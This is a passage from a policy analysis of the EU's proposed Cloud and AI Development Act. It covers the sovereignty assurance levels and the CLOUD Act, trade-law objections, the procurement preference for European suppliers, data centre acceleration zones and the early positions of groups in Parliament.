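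It is unclear whether the United States meets the first condition, because the EU's adequacy decision rests on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers only American companies that sign up to it. Under Recital 61, the Commission is to check whether an adequacy decision applies to a whole country or only to certified organisations, and whether it covers the processing involved in the service. The proposal also states that the framework does not remove concerns about dependence on foreign providers, because sovereignty includes the ability to keep operating.

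### The CLOUD Act and the kill switch

The US CLOUD Act is a larger obstacle. It also covers data stored abroad, so a data centre in Frankfurt gives no protection if the American parent company can obtain the data. Virkkunen said that the law made it "difficult for American companies to reach level 3", according to Agence Europe. The legal text is stricter than her remark suggests, because a company under American control cannot reach level 3 unless the Commission first approves the United States, whatever the company changes in its technology or organisation. The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) also concluded that level 3 practically excludes hyperscalers under US control.

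Encryption can reduce the risk of foreign access. If a customer encrypts files before uploading them and keeps the key, a provider that receives an American order can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage and backups but less well for a database or an office suite, because software normally has to decrypt data to process it.

Encryption does not protect against a kill switch, because a government can interrupt a service without seeing any data, for example by sanctioning the customer or banning the export of software updates. A customer can prepare by keeping copies of its data elsewhere and having a second provider ready. Article 29 requires governments to consider using several providers but does not require them to use more than one.

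There is still little evidence that such an interruption is likely. Besides the case of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, supporters of the act can point to one described on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' commentary. Nine days after the Commission presented its package, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended, which showed how exposed European users were. However, the act's definition of a cloud service excludes AI models, so a high assurance level for the hosting would not by itself have kept that model available. The argument for levels 3 and 4 therefore depends more on how much damage a cut-off would do to a police force or an army than on how often cut-offs happen.

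### One provider, two contracts

Suppose a large American cloud company bids through its Irish subsidiary to host a town's booking system for sports halls. The national risk assessment does not list this activity as contributing to public order, so the town needs a level 1 service. The subsidiary has its establishment and data centres in the EU. It must keep telemetry there too, and ensure that any support staff in America or India work under suitable controls. It also guarantees that US law does not require the early reporting of software flaws that level 1 forbids. It then assesses itself, publishes its statement and applies to the Irish authority for recognition. If the authority approves, the subsidiary can compete with European providers for the contract. The CLOUD Act does not affect the result, even though American authorities could still order the disclosure of names and addresses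 in the booking system.

Suppose the same subsidiary bids to host a police database of criminal investigations, for which the government has set level 3. Even if it hired only EU citizens and kept every copy of the data in Europe, it would fail because its American parent controls it. An auditor could not give it a positive opinion for level 3 unless the United States were approved under Article 18. Without that approval, the police could buy from it only under one of the exceptions in Article 30(4). A European company using the same American software could bid if the American supplier did not control it and it met the other criteria.

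The result is hardest to predict if the government sets level 2, say for a regional health authority's appointment system. The subsidiary may bid, but it must show that it prevents foreign access to customers' data. The annex does not specify how much certainty an auditor should demand. If auditors require a guarantee, no company subject to the CLOUD Act can give one for data it is able to decrypt, and Microsoft's representative told the French Senate that the company could not. If auditors accept less, then encryption, European staff and a commitment to fight American orders in court might together be enough. The Commission could settle this later in its audit rules, and its decision would greatly affect the market for services that matter to public order but do not need the strictest protection.

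### Does the scheme discriminate against foreign companies?

American industry objected on the day the Commission presented the proposal. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gave the reaction of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google. In October, the association published *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (CCIA, 2026), a paper on expanding capacity and "preserving choice".

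The Commission replies that its framework is open and non-discriminatory. Foreign-owned companies can qualify at levels 1 and 2, which Virkkunen said were the relevant levels for most public services. Level 3 has a route for partner countries, with the same conditions for all of them. This is a good answer to the claim that the act shuts foreign companies out of the public sector. But at level 3, two companies with identical technology, staff and security can still receive different results because of who owns them. Whether that is unfair depends on whether ownership creates a risk that other safeguards cannot remove, and the CLOUD Act is good evidence that it does.

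EU trade commitments make this a legal question as well. The EU and the United States are both parties to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. For the contracts it covers, the agreement bars governments from treating a locally established supplier less favourably because of its foreign ownership. The control test at level 3 does this, so the EU needs an exception. The proposal relies on Article III:2(a) of the agreement, which permits measures necessary to protect public morals, order or safety. This explains why the risk assessments cover whether an activity contributes to public order, even though that is an odd basis for deciding how well to protect a hospital's data.

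The exception covers only measures that are necessary and are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The EU's case would be strong for police databases and military logistics, but weaker if governments assigned level 3 to many routine services. A complainant could also quote the act's passages about strengthening European providers as evidence that public order was a pretext.

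The US government's formal response to the act is unconfirmed as of 6 December 2026, but the European Parliament's researchers note that the United States has increased its pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the two sides agreed to address unjustified digital trade barriers, without settling which barriers are unjustified. Washington could use that wording against the control test, and the Commission could answer that protecting public order justifies the test. In *CADA Act* (2026), the French technology site LeMagIT judged in late November that the draft favoured European competitors despite the local controls American providers had added, but that this advantage might disappear from the final text.

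### Would the scheme preserve the status quo?

European critics make almost the opposite complaint. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future and Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the scheme is more likely to preserve the present market than to help European alternatives grow. The university's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) presents similar criticism from researchers at Irion's institute, so the two publications should not count as independent assessments.

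They first object to the public order test. Around 70% of public sector activities would be at level 1, where governments would not examine the risks of foreign access or interruption. American providers can meet most of the level 1 criteria with data centres they already have in Europe. Warso and Irion also fear that the levels would become a maximum, so a city might be unable to demand stronger protection for an ordinary service. They want authorities to be free to ask for higher levels outside public order activities, and would prefer to remove the public order test or at least define it broadly.

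They also find gaps in the higher levels. Level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with American hyperscalers, although the Commission writes in recital 48 that such tailored services do not solve the problem of foreign laws or possible disruption. Level 3 appears to exclude them, but the Commission could approve the United States after the act has passed. The authors therefore want a public consultation before any approval and a published assessment of how the country meets each condition. They also object to leaving out hardware, since software depends on it, and consider the rule on AI training too narrow. The rule covers data generated by using a service, but does not clearly cover everything a customer stores there or stop a provider from training its own AI on customers' data within the EU.

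The Commission responds that the requirements should be proportionate. Recital 52 states that most public services do not need the highest levels, and requiring them everywhere would force many authorities to move systems at considerable cost. European providers, with about 15% of the market, might struggle to take on so many customers at once. The share of activities is also a poor measure of the risk, because the other 30% would include the work for which a leak or interruption would be most serious.

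Both sides have a point because the act aims both to protect the most sensitive public data and to reduce the hyperscalers' share of public spending. Levels 3 and 4 would be a real change for the first aim, but the levels alone would probably do little for the second, which would depend more on the act's separate preference for European suppliers. Trade law makes it difficult to do much more. Removing the public order test, as Warso and Irion suggest, would give European providers a larger protected market but weaken the exception the EU relies on to discriminate by ownership. A broad definition of public order would be easier to defend, as long as governments could explain why each activity needed protection.

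Andrii Paziuk of Ukraine's National Aviation University makes a different criticism. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026), the proposal treats a public institution mainly as a buyer of approved services, not as an administration that must remain able to carry out its legal duties. A European-owned provider can go bankrupt or suffer a cyberattack, and a level 4 grade would be little use to a tax office without staff who could move its records elsewhere. The duty to consider several providers only partly addresses this, and Warso and Irion want using several to be the default.

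Extending the scheme to private companies would also strengthen it. Under Article 31, private operators in highly critical sectors such as energy and banking may assess their own cloud risks. These assessments would become compulsory only if the Commission adopted a further act, which could also require measures to reduce the risks. Eurosmart (2026), a digital security industry group, wants compulsory assessments and the use of level 3 or 4 services in these sectors. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that Europe's large telecoms operators welcomed the general direction of a draft report in Parliament but warned against extending mandatory requirements to private critical operators. Such an extension would change the market more than the public sector rules alone, but private companies would bear the cost.

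### Could 27 national assessments produce 27 different systems?

The levels would be the same everywhere, but each government would decide where to use them. One might require level 2 for hospital records and its neighbour level 3. An American subsidiary could then sell the same service to hospitals on one side of the border but not the other. A European provider recognised at level 3 could sell on both sides, so the differences would mainly hurt companies that could not go above level 2. The fragmentation that the CCIA warns about could happen this way despite the common criteria. Connect Europe (2026), the telecoms operators' association, supports common European criteria but asks for proportionate requirements that avoid unnecessary duplication and fragmentation.

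The Commission acknowledges in recital 63 that different national approaches to classifying data could undermine the consistent application of the framework. The proposal tries to limit this risk through the common method, guidance on which levels suit which categories of information, and the Commission's power to replace a government's choice. Even an imperfect common system could be an improvement, because some member states have or are preparing their own sovereignty rules, and providers must satisfy each set separately.

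The power to correct national assessments is the strongest of these safeguards but may be the hardest to use. The EU treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and a government would probably object to instructions on where to keep its intelligence files. The Commission would also need the support of enough states in the committee that votes on implementing acts. It would have a better chance of succeeding in less sensitive areas, such as health or water supply.

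Warso and Irion also object that the proposal concentrates too much power in the Commission, which foreign governments could pressure. They want an independent board of national authorities to ensure consistency. The US government would find it harder to influence a board through trade talks. But the board's members would come from the national administrations whose differences it was supposed to reduce, so they might still disagree.

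### The precedent of the EUCS

The member states had already failed to agree on the EUCS, which grew out of the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That act created a system of European certificates, and the Commission asked ENISA to design one for the cloud. The agency published a first draft in December 2020 with three grades called basic, substantial and high. The work was supposed to be a technical exercise, replacing national certificates with one that providers could use throughout the EU.

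Later drafts added sovereignty requirements for the most sensitive services. A provider would have needed its headquarters in the EU and protection from foreign laws, as under France's SecNumCloud standard. France led the support for these requirements, while the Netherlands and other governments feared higher costs, less choice and conflict with the United States. American providers also opposed them. In spring 2024, a new draft dropped the requirements, and providers would instead have disclosed which foreign laws applied to them. European companies including Deutsche Telekom and Airbus protested, and the member states postponed a decision. The scheme had still not been adopted when the Commission proposed the act in June 2026.

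The proposal tries to avoid repeating the EUCS dispute by separating sovereignty from technical security. The Commission now considers cybersecurity certification unsuitable for non-technical sovereignty concerns, and plans to resume work on the EUCS. Annex II would contain the rules on ownership and foreign law, while the EUCS would certify technical security. Levels 2 and 3 require only the EUCS's middle grade, "substantial", so they do not depend on agreement on the top grade, where the dispute arose.

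The procedure is also different. The EUCS criteria were to become law through an implementing act, with no vote in Parliament. This time Parliament and the Council would decide on the criteria openly, and a qualified majority of governments would be enough in the Council. But Article 16 would let the Commission amend the criteria afterwards through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, or five if either extends the deadline. Governments that lost in the negotiations could therefore try again when the Commission reviewed the criteria, which would happen at least every 18 months.

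Certification could also revive the old dispute. Until the EUCS is in place, the annex applies national certification schemes, where they exist, at levels 2 and 3. If France's level 2 requirement were SecNumCloud, which limits foreign ownership, American-controlled providers could lose access to French contracts that the act would otherwise leave open to them. The annex does not specify whether the provider's or the buyer's country determines which scheme applies.

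## How would the act favour European suppliers and speed up data centres?

The assurance levels determine which providers may sell cloud services to a public authority. Article 32 would influence which of them wins the contract by giving bidders credit for using European technology. The proposal would also let authorities buy cloud services jointly, lend each other spare capacity and use more open source software. Its data centre measures have met less opposition than these purchasing rules, partly because they could also benefit American companies.

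### How the European added value criterion works

Public buyers usually score bids on price and quality, and the highest total wins. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems would also have to score what each bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. They would assess:

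- how far the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, for example by using software or hardware designed or made in the EU
- how far it uses technology developed in the EU, including the results of EU-funded research
- whether the innovation behind the service makes Europe's supply more secure
- whether the main computing, storage and network hardware comes from the EU or, if that is not feasible, from a foreign source that makes supply more secure

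Agence Europe reported that the criterion would account for 15 points out of 120, or 12.5% of the total, but Article 32 sets no number. The figure appears only in recital 67, under which buyers "could consider" it as a maximum. A recital explains a law and can guide the courts, but it does not impose a duty, so a buyer could allot 5 points to the criterion, or perhaps 20, as long as it remains "ancillary and not decisive".

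Suppose that a ministry follows the recital. It keeps 105 points for price, technical quality and everything else, and receives two bids:

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| All other criteria (maximum 105) | 84 | 92 |
| European added value (maximum 15) | 13 | 3 |
| Total (maximum 120) | 97 | 95 |

Bid A wins by 97 to 95, although B scored eight points more on the other criteria. The criterion has its largest effect when one bid earns all 15 points and the other earns none. The first bid then wins if it trails by less than 15 points on the other criteria, and ties if it trails by exactly 15. If the ministry awards only whole points, the criterion can overturn a gap of at most 14.

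How much more A could charge than B and still win depends on the weight given to price. Suppose price is worth 50 points, with the cheapest bid getting all 50 and more expensive bids getting proportionally fewer. If A and B were equal in technical quality, A's ten-point lead on European added value would let it win at a price almost 25% above B's. If price were worth 80 points, the margin would shrink to about 14%. In practice, the lead would often be smaller, since European and American providers largely rely on the same foreign processors and so could expect similar scores for hardware.

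The criterion must not be decisive, but in the example it decides the result, which creates a legal problem. If "not decisive" ruled that out, the criterion could never have any effect. The phrase more likely means that the criterion must weigh much less than price and technical quality, as recital 67 explains. But a losing bidder could still challenge that reading in court. Parliament and the Council could reduce the uncertainty by moving the 15-point maximum into the article and deleting "not decisive".

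The word "innovative" could matter even more, because Article 32 applies to innovative cloud services and AI systems but the proposal does not define the term, and recital 67 omits it. A contract for an AI system that sorts benefit claims would probably qualify. One for ordinary file storage or email might not, even though an authority could most easily choose a European provider for such routine services.

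The criterion also differs from the assurance levels in what it counts as European. From level 3 upwards, the levels depend on who controls the provider. The Article 32 criterion depends mainly on where the technology comes from, so an American company could earn points with software that its engineers developed in Munich. A French-controlled provider that runs Google's software could pass the ownership test for level 3 and still score poorly on the criterion. Article 32 also gives credit for hardware designed or made in the EU, whereas the levels cover where a service's infrastructure is located but not where its hardware was made.

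### Is the preference too weak or too strong?

One argument for a stronger preference is that 15 points help only a European bidder that is already close to winning. They make no difference if no European company bids, for example because the authority has built its systems around Amazon's tools and writes its tender to fit them. Warso and Irion also doubt that public buyers could use the proposal to build up an open source European alternative. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, had warned in its submission to the Commission's consultation, *Cloud & AI Development Act*, that the act would fail if it did not deal with the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

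This criticism is strongest at level 1, where most public activities would fall. American providers can qualify for that level with few changes, so European companies' main advantage there would be the added value criterion. Parliament and the Council could strengthen this advantage by deleting the word "innovative", setting a minimum weight for the criterion or reserving some contracts for European suppliers. Reserving contracts would have the surest effect but be the hardest to reconcile with the EU's trade commitments.

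Opponents object to the intervention itself. In *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, an EU Tech Loop opinion piece published by Euronews, Markeviciute (2026) calls the act "intrusive market engineering" and argues that the EU could not triple its data centre market in five to seven years without it. The CCIA's charge of discrimination, in the statement by Peters, applies to the whole act. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, is less hostile. Its position paper, *Cloud AI Development Act*, welcomes the proposal but asks for openness to trusted partners, without diluting the framework.

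The fear of higher prices is reasonable, because a preference for European suppliers has an effect only when it makes a buyer reject the bid it would otherwise have chosen. The buyer may then pay more or get lower quality. The European Commission expects public authorities to recover their costs through faster procurement and, in the long run, cheaper IT systems. This may happen where a new supplier frees an authority from a dominant provider's price increases, but the savings would come years after the expense.

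The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments, let the proposal go ahead after an earlier negative opinion. In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), it asked the Commission to add the costs of moving data and adapting software to the summary table of costs and benefits, because they affected the total. Authorities would incur these costs mostly when an assurance level forced them to change provider, but also whenever Article 32 changed the winner of a contract.

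Retaliation is harder to assess. The Agreement on Government Procurement also bars governments from taking account of "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. Awarding points for hardware made in the EU looks very much like an offset. The EU relies on the agreement's public order exception to justify the assurance levels. That defence fits Article 32 badly, because the criterion would apply to a library's AI catalogue as well as to a police database. Giving the criterion only ancillary weight makes the measure milder but does not obviously make it lawful.

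The United States could therefore challenge the 15 points more easily than the much stricter ownership rule at level 3. It could bring a case at the World Trade Organization or respond directly, with tariffs or limits on European companies' access to American public contracts. This might hurt European exporters of cars or machinery, who would gain nothing from the preference for cloud suppliers. No such response to Article 32 is confirmed as of 6 December 2026.

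### Smaller suppliers and joint purchasing

The proposal also tries to help smaller companies. Article 33 tells member states to aim to award at least 25% of their procurement of cloud services and AI systems to innovative small and medium-sized enterprises. Governments would report each year on the number and value of the contracts these companies win, but would face no penalty for missing the target. Recital 68 describes a narrower aim, a quarter of procurement procedures for innovation, which a government could meet while giving almost all its ordinary cloud spending to hyperscalers. The Article 33 target itself does not require the companies to be European.

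Many public bodies lack the money, staff or expertise to negotiate with a large provider. Articles 37 to 40 would address this through joint purchasing, by letting the Commission buy data centre services, cloud services, software and AI systems for them. The Commission and at least two member states would first sign an agreement. A steering committee of the Commission and the participating states would approve the strategy, and the Commission would run the tenders and award the contracts. Participating authorities could then order services under those contracts without running a full tender of their own. The Commission could also buy services wholesale and resell them.

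A city might be able to join even if its national government stays out. Under Article 38(7), an authority's participation does not depend on its member state's, but the preceding paragraph mentions only authorities from participating states. Parliament and the Council would need to settle whether such cities can join, since some governments may not want their cities to buy through the EU.

It is uncertain how much joint purchasing would help European suppliers. A company that sells to one region could reach customers across the EU through a single contract, but a contract for hundreds of authorities might be so large that only a hyperscaler could fulfil it. Dividing contracts into smaller lots would help, and Article 33 mentions this as a way to include smaller firms. The text also has a gap, because Article 32 addresses "contracting authorities", a term taken from a directive on national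 procurement, and, unlike Article 30, does not mention the EU institutions. Recital 45 suggests that the procurement rules should cover them. If Article 32 does not cover them, the largest joint tenders might not have to reward European added value.

### The EuroCloud Federation

Some public bodies also have unused capacity in their own data centres. The EuroCloud Federation would let EU institutions and national, regional and local bodies share this capacity voluntarily. The Commission would run a platform with a catalogue of available services and tools for exchanging computing power, storage and network resources. For example, a national computing centre in one country could host a backup system for a ministry in another.

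Only public bodies could take part. A public body that shares a service must own the hardware, either directly or through an entity it controls. That entity cannot have any direct private investors and must do more than 80% of its work for the public body that controls it. The owner may charge only for the extra costs of sharing, such as keeping one user's data separate from another's. Under these conditions, the arrangement would count as cooperation between public bodies and would not require a tender.

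The federation could reduce dependence on American providers without any preference for European companies, because an authority using it would not be buying on the market. For the same reason, it would not bring European cloud companies any customers and might take some away. It is also unclear how much capacity public bodies have to spare. The Commission expects the federation and joint purchasing together to bring in about €54 million in fees between 2029 and 2034, which suggests it is planning for modest services in those years.

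### Open source would remain a choice

Article 41 has the words "open source first" in its heading, but it would only require the EU and its member states to take measures to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open source components when they build cloud and AI systems. Public bodies could still weigh security, functions, total cost and other objective factors. Under this article, they would not have to justify choosing a proprietary office suite.

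Article 42 creates a firmer duty, but only for bodies that have decided to publish software they own under an open source licence. They would have to list the software in a catalogue connected to a central EU catalogue, where other administrations could find it. A town that wrote a program for parking permits could keep the code to itself, but if it published the code, a town in another country could adapt the program instead of paying for a new one. A network of public open source offices would meet at least twice a year to share experience and guidance.

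Recital 84 refers to an obligation to carry out an "open-source assessment", but no article imposes one. The phrase may come from an earlier draft. Parliament could cite it to argue for adding the duty, which would make authorities at least compare open source products with proprietary ones before they buy. This would go further than the encouragement in Article 41 but still leave the choice to the buyer.

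An authority that uses open source software can inspect and change it, so it can more easily hire another company to run it. But the software still needs servers, and a hyperscaler can host it as well as anyone. The benefit to European suppliers would therefore depend on whether authorities also bought hosting and maintenance from them.

### The aim of tripling data centre capacity

Buyers can choose European services only if providers have data centres to run them. The explanatory memorandum states the aim of tripling EU data centre capacity in five to seven years and meeting the EU's full needs by 2035. The Commission puts capacity at 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, so tripling it would bring it to about 37 gigawatts. That would require growth of about 17% a year over seven years, or almost 25% a year over five.

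The Commission has given more than one deadline. In March, Virkkunen (2026) told Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the aim was to triple capacity by 2030. The financial statement attached to the proposal also gives 2030, but five to seven years from June 2026 would end between 2031 and 2033. None of these dates appears in the proposal's articles. The Commission would have to monitor capacity, demand and the gap between them, but missing the target would not break the law.

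The main tool is the data centre acceleration zone. Every member state where companies are deploying data centre capacity would have to designate at least one within six months of the act entering into force. When choosing a site, the member state would consider electricity and network connections, clean energy, nearby users of waste heat and the environmental impact, and would favour previously developed land. Where appropriate, it would also analyse the zone's future energy needs so that grid operators could plan for them.

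The state would carry out environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone and then issue a general permit, which the proposal calls an aggregated baseline permit. A company that wanted to build there would need further permits only for matters specific to its installation. A single information point would help it with the applications, and the authorities would have at most 12 months to complete the procedure. Where national law gives special status to projects of national significance, data centres in the zone would receive the highest such status.

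The 12-month deadline would improve on the average of more than 20 months that the Polish presidency reported in 2025. But the 12 months start only when the company has submitted a comprehensive application, and Article 13 does not specify what happens if an authority misses the deadline. The general permit also moves much of the scrutiny earlier, so residents worried about noise or water use would have to raise many of their objections before they knew which data centres companies would build.

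Electricity is the more serious limit. Recital 41 excludes grid connection permits from the general permit, and a fast building permit is of little use in a city where the grid has no spare power. The proposal would steer zones towards places with enough grid capacity and ask states to make connection procedures clearer. It also relies on the European Grids Package, a separate set of measures that would let countries connect projects that are ready to build before others that have only waited longer. These steps could help from the early 2030s, but new power lines often take longer to build than the data centres they supply.

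The zones can add little capacity by 2030. Even a company that applied as soon as a zone opened might need a year to get its permit and, by the Polish presidency's figures, another one to two years to build. Most of the capacity that opens by 2030 will therefore have to come from projects that companies start without the act.

### Strategic projects and the money behind them

The Commission could also designate individual data centres as strategic projects after an open call. A project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

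- It supports essential public services such as research, health care or public safety.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid stable, for example by combining a data centre with clean energy and storage.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major shortage of computing capacity in its area and contributes to the local economy.

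None of the criteria concerns ownership, so an American hyperscaler could qualify with an efficient data centre that stores electricity for the grid. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), the designation may bring support and priority in some administrative procedures. However, Article 14 contains the criteria but no specific benefits. The benefits appear in the recitals, which say that strategic projects should receive support from EU programmes and that member states may help them within the limits of state aid law.

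The act has no investment fund of its own. The financial statement provides about €34.6 million from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, of which €25.2 million would pay for Commission staff. Money for research or data centres would have to come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and, later, from the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. Strategic projects that met that fund's conditions would receive its "competitiveness seal", a quality label. But Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the fund and the long-term budget, so the seal guarantees no particular sum.

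Public computing time is a more concrete form of support. The Commission could recognise projects to develop frontier AI, meaning models at or near the state of the art, if at least three member states pooled computing resources for them. The EU would then at least match their contribution from its share of Europe's public supercomputers, as far as capacity allowed. This could help European model developers that cannot afford hyperscalers' prices, but it would not add capacity by itself.

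Private investors would therefore have to pay for most of the new data centres. The industry seems willing to do so. EUDCA (2026), the European data centre operators' association, welcomed the act two days after its publication as an important step towards meeting the need for computing power. During the consultation, CCIA Europe (2025), which represents the American hyperscalers among others, had asked for faster permits and adapted zoning rules. Companies that oppose the ownership rules would therefore also gain from the zones.

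### Connect Europe's objection to the zones

Connect Europe, the association of Europe's large telecoms operators, supports faster deployment but argues in its November 2026 position paper that concentrating capacity in zones would favour large, centralised projects. A few companies with enough money could take up the available land and power, leaving less for smaller European operators. Projects outside the zones would still face the old procedures, which would create a "two-speed" system.

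The association wants the act to support edge computing as well. An edge node is a small computing site close to its users, which shortens the delay before they get a response. Telecoms companies already own many buildings that could house such nodes, including old telephone exchanges. Connect Europe therefore asks for a definition of cloud infrastructure that covers edge nodes, priority for modernising existing sites, and simpler permits for all data centre and edge projects, wherever they are. It also wants the choice of strategic projects to take into account European control and a diversity of providers.

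These requests would suit its members, who would receive support for buildings they already own. The concern about concentration is still plausible, because the proposal does not limit how much of a zone one company may occupy. Article 11 requires fair and non-discriminatory access and forbids companies from reserving resources speculatively or shutting out competitors. A hyperscaler therefore could not hold land without using it, but could still fill the land with data centres.

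Part of the request needs only a clarification. Recital 38 already mentions the expansion and modernisation of data centres in zones, and a country could designate several small zones instead of one large one. Extending fast permits to every site would be a bigger change. It would help a telecoms operator convert an exchange in a small town, but it would also remove one of the few incentives for large data centres to move to places with enough electricity. Simpler permits for projects below a certain power limit could address much of the operators' concern while keeping that incentive.

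### The postponed sustainability rating

Faster permits could bring more data centres that strain local electricity and water supplies. If a government sets sustainability requirements for its zones, Article 11 obliges it to use common EU indicators for matters such as energy and water use. But the article sets no level of performance that data centres must meet on these indicators, so one country could require very low water use while its neighbour accepts almost any level. The European Commission justifies the act partly as a way to avoid such a race to the bottom between countries.

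A common rating could make up for some of this. The explanatory memorandum relies on a rating scheme under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive to identify sustainable data centres. The 2024 regulation that defines the indicators was only the scheme's first phase. Critics object that the Commission has since postponed the rating. As of 6 December 2026, a new date and the Commission's reply to this criticism are unconfirmed.

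Because of the delay, governments may designate zones and issue general permits before any rating exists. They could still compare data centres using the indicators, but investors and town councils would have no simple grade to rely on. The Commission would face a similar difficulty in deciding which strategic projects have "highly sustainable" features, a phrase the proposal does not define. Setting minimum values in the act would solve the problem sooner than a rating could, but operators in hot or dry regions would find some of them harder to meet.

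### Overlap with two other acts

Other laws could change these rules before they take effect. The most important for Article 32 is the Commission's planned public procurement act, which would reform the general rules on how authorities buy, now set mainly by directives adopted in 2014. The Commission has long intended the reform to allow a preference for European products in strategic sectors, but the final requirements are unconfirmed.

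The European Commission defends a separate rule for the cloud by arguing that the sector's dependence on foreign providers is too specific a problem for general procurement law. That argument makes sense for the assurance levels, which cover issues such as remote access and foreign disclosure orders. It is less convincing for European added value, since buyers of trains or medical equipment also care about secure supply. If general procurement law had its own preference for European suppliers, a hospital that bought laptops and cloud storage in one tender might have to apply two definitions of "European" to the same bid.

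A specific law normally takes precedence over a general one, but this does not help much if both can apply at once. Parliament and the Council could state in CADA that, for cloud services and AI systems, Article 32 replaces any general preference, or they could delete the article and leave the matter to the procurement act. Deleting it would be simpler for buyers, but cloud suppliers would depend on a different negotiation with its own timetable. CADA also takes several definitions from the 2014 directives, so the legislators would have to update those references if the reform replaced the directives.

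The Industrial Accelerator Act overlaps with the data centre measures. The Commission proposed it to speed up permits for manufacturing, with one digital procedure for each project and at least one industrial acceleration area or cluster in every member state. It left data centres out because their needs differ from those of factories, and presents the zones in CADA as the counterpart for data centres. On paper, the two acts therefore cover different buildings. A factory that makes servers would fall under the Industrial Accelerator Act, and the data centre that uses them would fall under CADA.

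Factory areas and data centre zones could easily compete in practice. A region might have one of each on the same power line, with separate contact points and permit procedures. If Parliament and the Council extended the Industrial Accelerator Act to data centres, its contact points and procedures would directly duplicate CADA's. National governments could avoid some of this duplication by giving both tasks to the same office and planning the electricity supply together. CADA already lets them use an existing information point set up under EU telecoms law.

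The zones also depend on a proposed regulation to speed up environmental assessments. Article 13 of CADA would treat data centres in the zones as strategic projects under that regulation, which would give them access to its faster procedures. If Parliament and the Council weakened those procedures when negotiating the regulation, data centres in the zones would benefit less, even if CADA itself did not change.

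## Where do the political groups in Parliament stand?

Parliament has no confirmed position on the act. Members from six of its eight political groups have commented on the sovereignty package since June 2026, and none asked for weaker sovereignty rules. Their main complaints were that the rules could differ from country to country and would do too little for European suppliers. The groups differ on what makes a provider European. The centre-right EPP will probably decide that question because a majority is hard to form without it, but its position is unconfirmed.

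### Who is handling the act?

As of 6 December 2026, the lead committee, the committees giving opinions and the rapporteur are all unconfirmed. The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) is the most likely lead. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) lists ITRE as the committee responsible for that January resolution. ITRE also requested a study of Europe's dependence on foreign software. The liberal group Renew quoted three members in its reaction to the package and introduced two of them by their roles in ITRE.

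The internal market committee could also reasonably claim part of the act, since it usually deals with public procurement. Parliament can let two committees lead together, as it did for the EU's AI Act, which had two rapporteurs. If it did so here, members who specialise in procurement would have a much larger say over the preference for European suppliers in Article 32.

The only confirmed appointment is Nicola Zingaretti, who leads the Italian Democratic Party's members in Parliament. Magenta (2026), in *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*, reported on 23 July that he would follow the act for the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). The headline calls him the rapporteur, but the article calls him the group's shadow rapporteur. The rapporteur should therefore come from another group, because a group that holds the post does not need a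 shadow.

Zingaretti's own statements are more about public investment than about excluding foreign companies. In a speech to Parliament on 21 January, the day before the vote on the resolution, Zingaretti (2026) complained that Europeans regulate what they have not built. He argued that whoever owns AI models and data centres influences people's choices and, ultimately, democracy. He proposed common investment, a single market and partnerships between states, companies and universities. When he was appointed, he promised to work for innovation, technological autonomy and competitiveness. He did not specify in either statement which sovereignty level a hospital or a tax office should need, or how many points a European bid should get.

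### Is there a draft report?

A draft report probably exists, but its text is unconfirmed. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), published on 11 November, had a second headline saying that Parliament was presenting a report to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign cloud and AI. Telecompaper also reported a reaction from Connect Europe that refers to a draft report.

The telecoms operators' warning against mandatory requirements for private companies suggests that the draft may propose introducing them directly, whereas Article 31 leaves them to a possible later act. But the operators could also have been warning against amendments they expected from other members, or against the Commission's own option of a later act.

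Even if the draft's text were known, it would not show Parliament's position, because the other groups can still amend it heavily, as they did with Sarah Knafo's draft in 2025.

No amendments to the act are confirmed either, but the groups' public statements show which parts of the proposal they may try to change. The table matches those statements to the relevant articles. The matching is an interpretation, because members mostly spoke about the package in general and seldom cited an article.

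| Part of the proposal | What members or groups asked for | Who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty risk assessments (Article 29) | Consistent results across member states | Individual EPP, S&D and Green members |
| Criteria for the four levels (Annex II) | A clear definition of a sovereign cloud | Renew, as a group |
| Approval of partner countries (Article 18) | A clear statement that the US is no longer a trusted partner for the public sector | One EPP member |
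| Support for new capacity (Article 14 and EU funding) | An EU registered office and European ownership as essential criteria | S&D, as a group |
| Preference for European suppliers (Article 32) | Real incentives that help European industry gain market share | One S&D member |
| Sustainability of data centres (Article 11) | The postponed environmental rating | Individual S&D and Green members |
| Open source (Articles 41 and 42) | Support for European contributions to open source projects | One Renew member |

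### Three groups worry about national assessments

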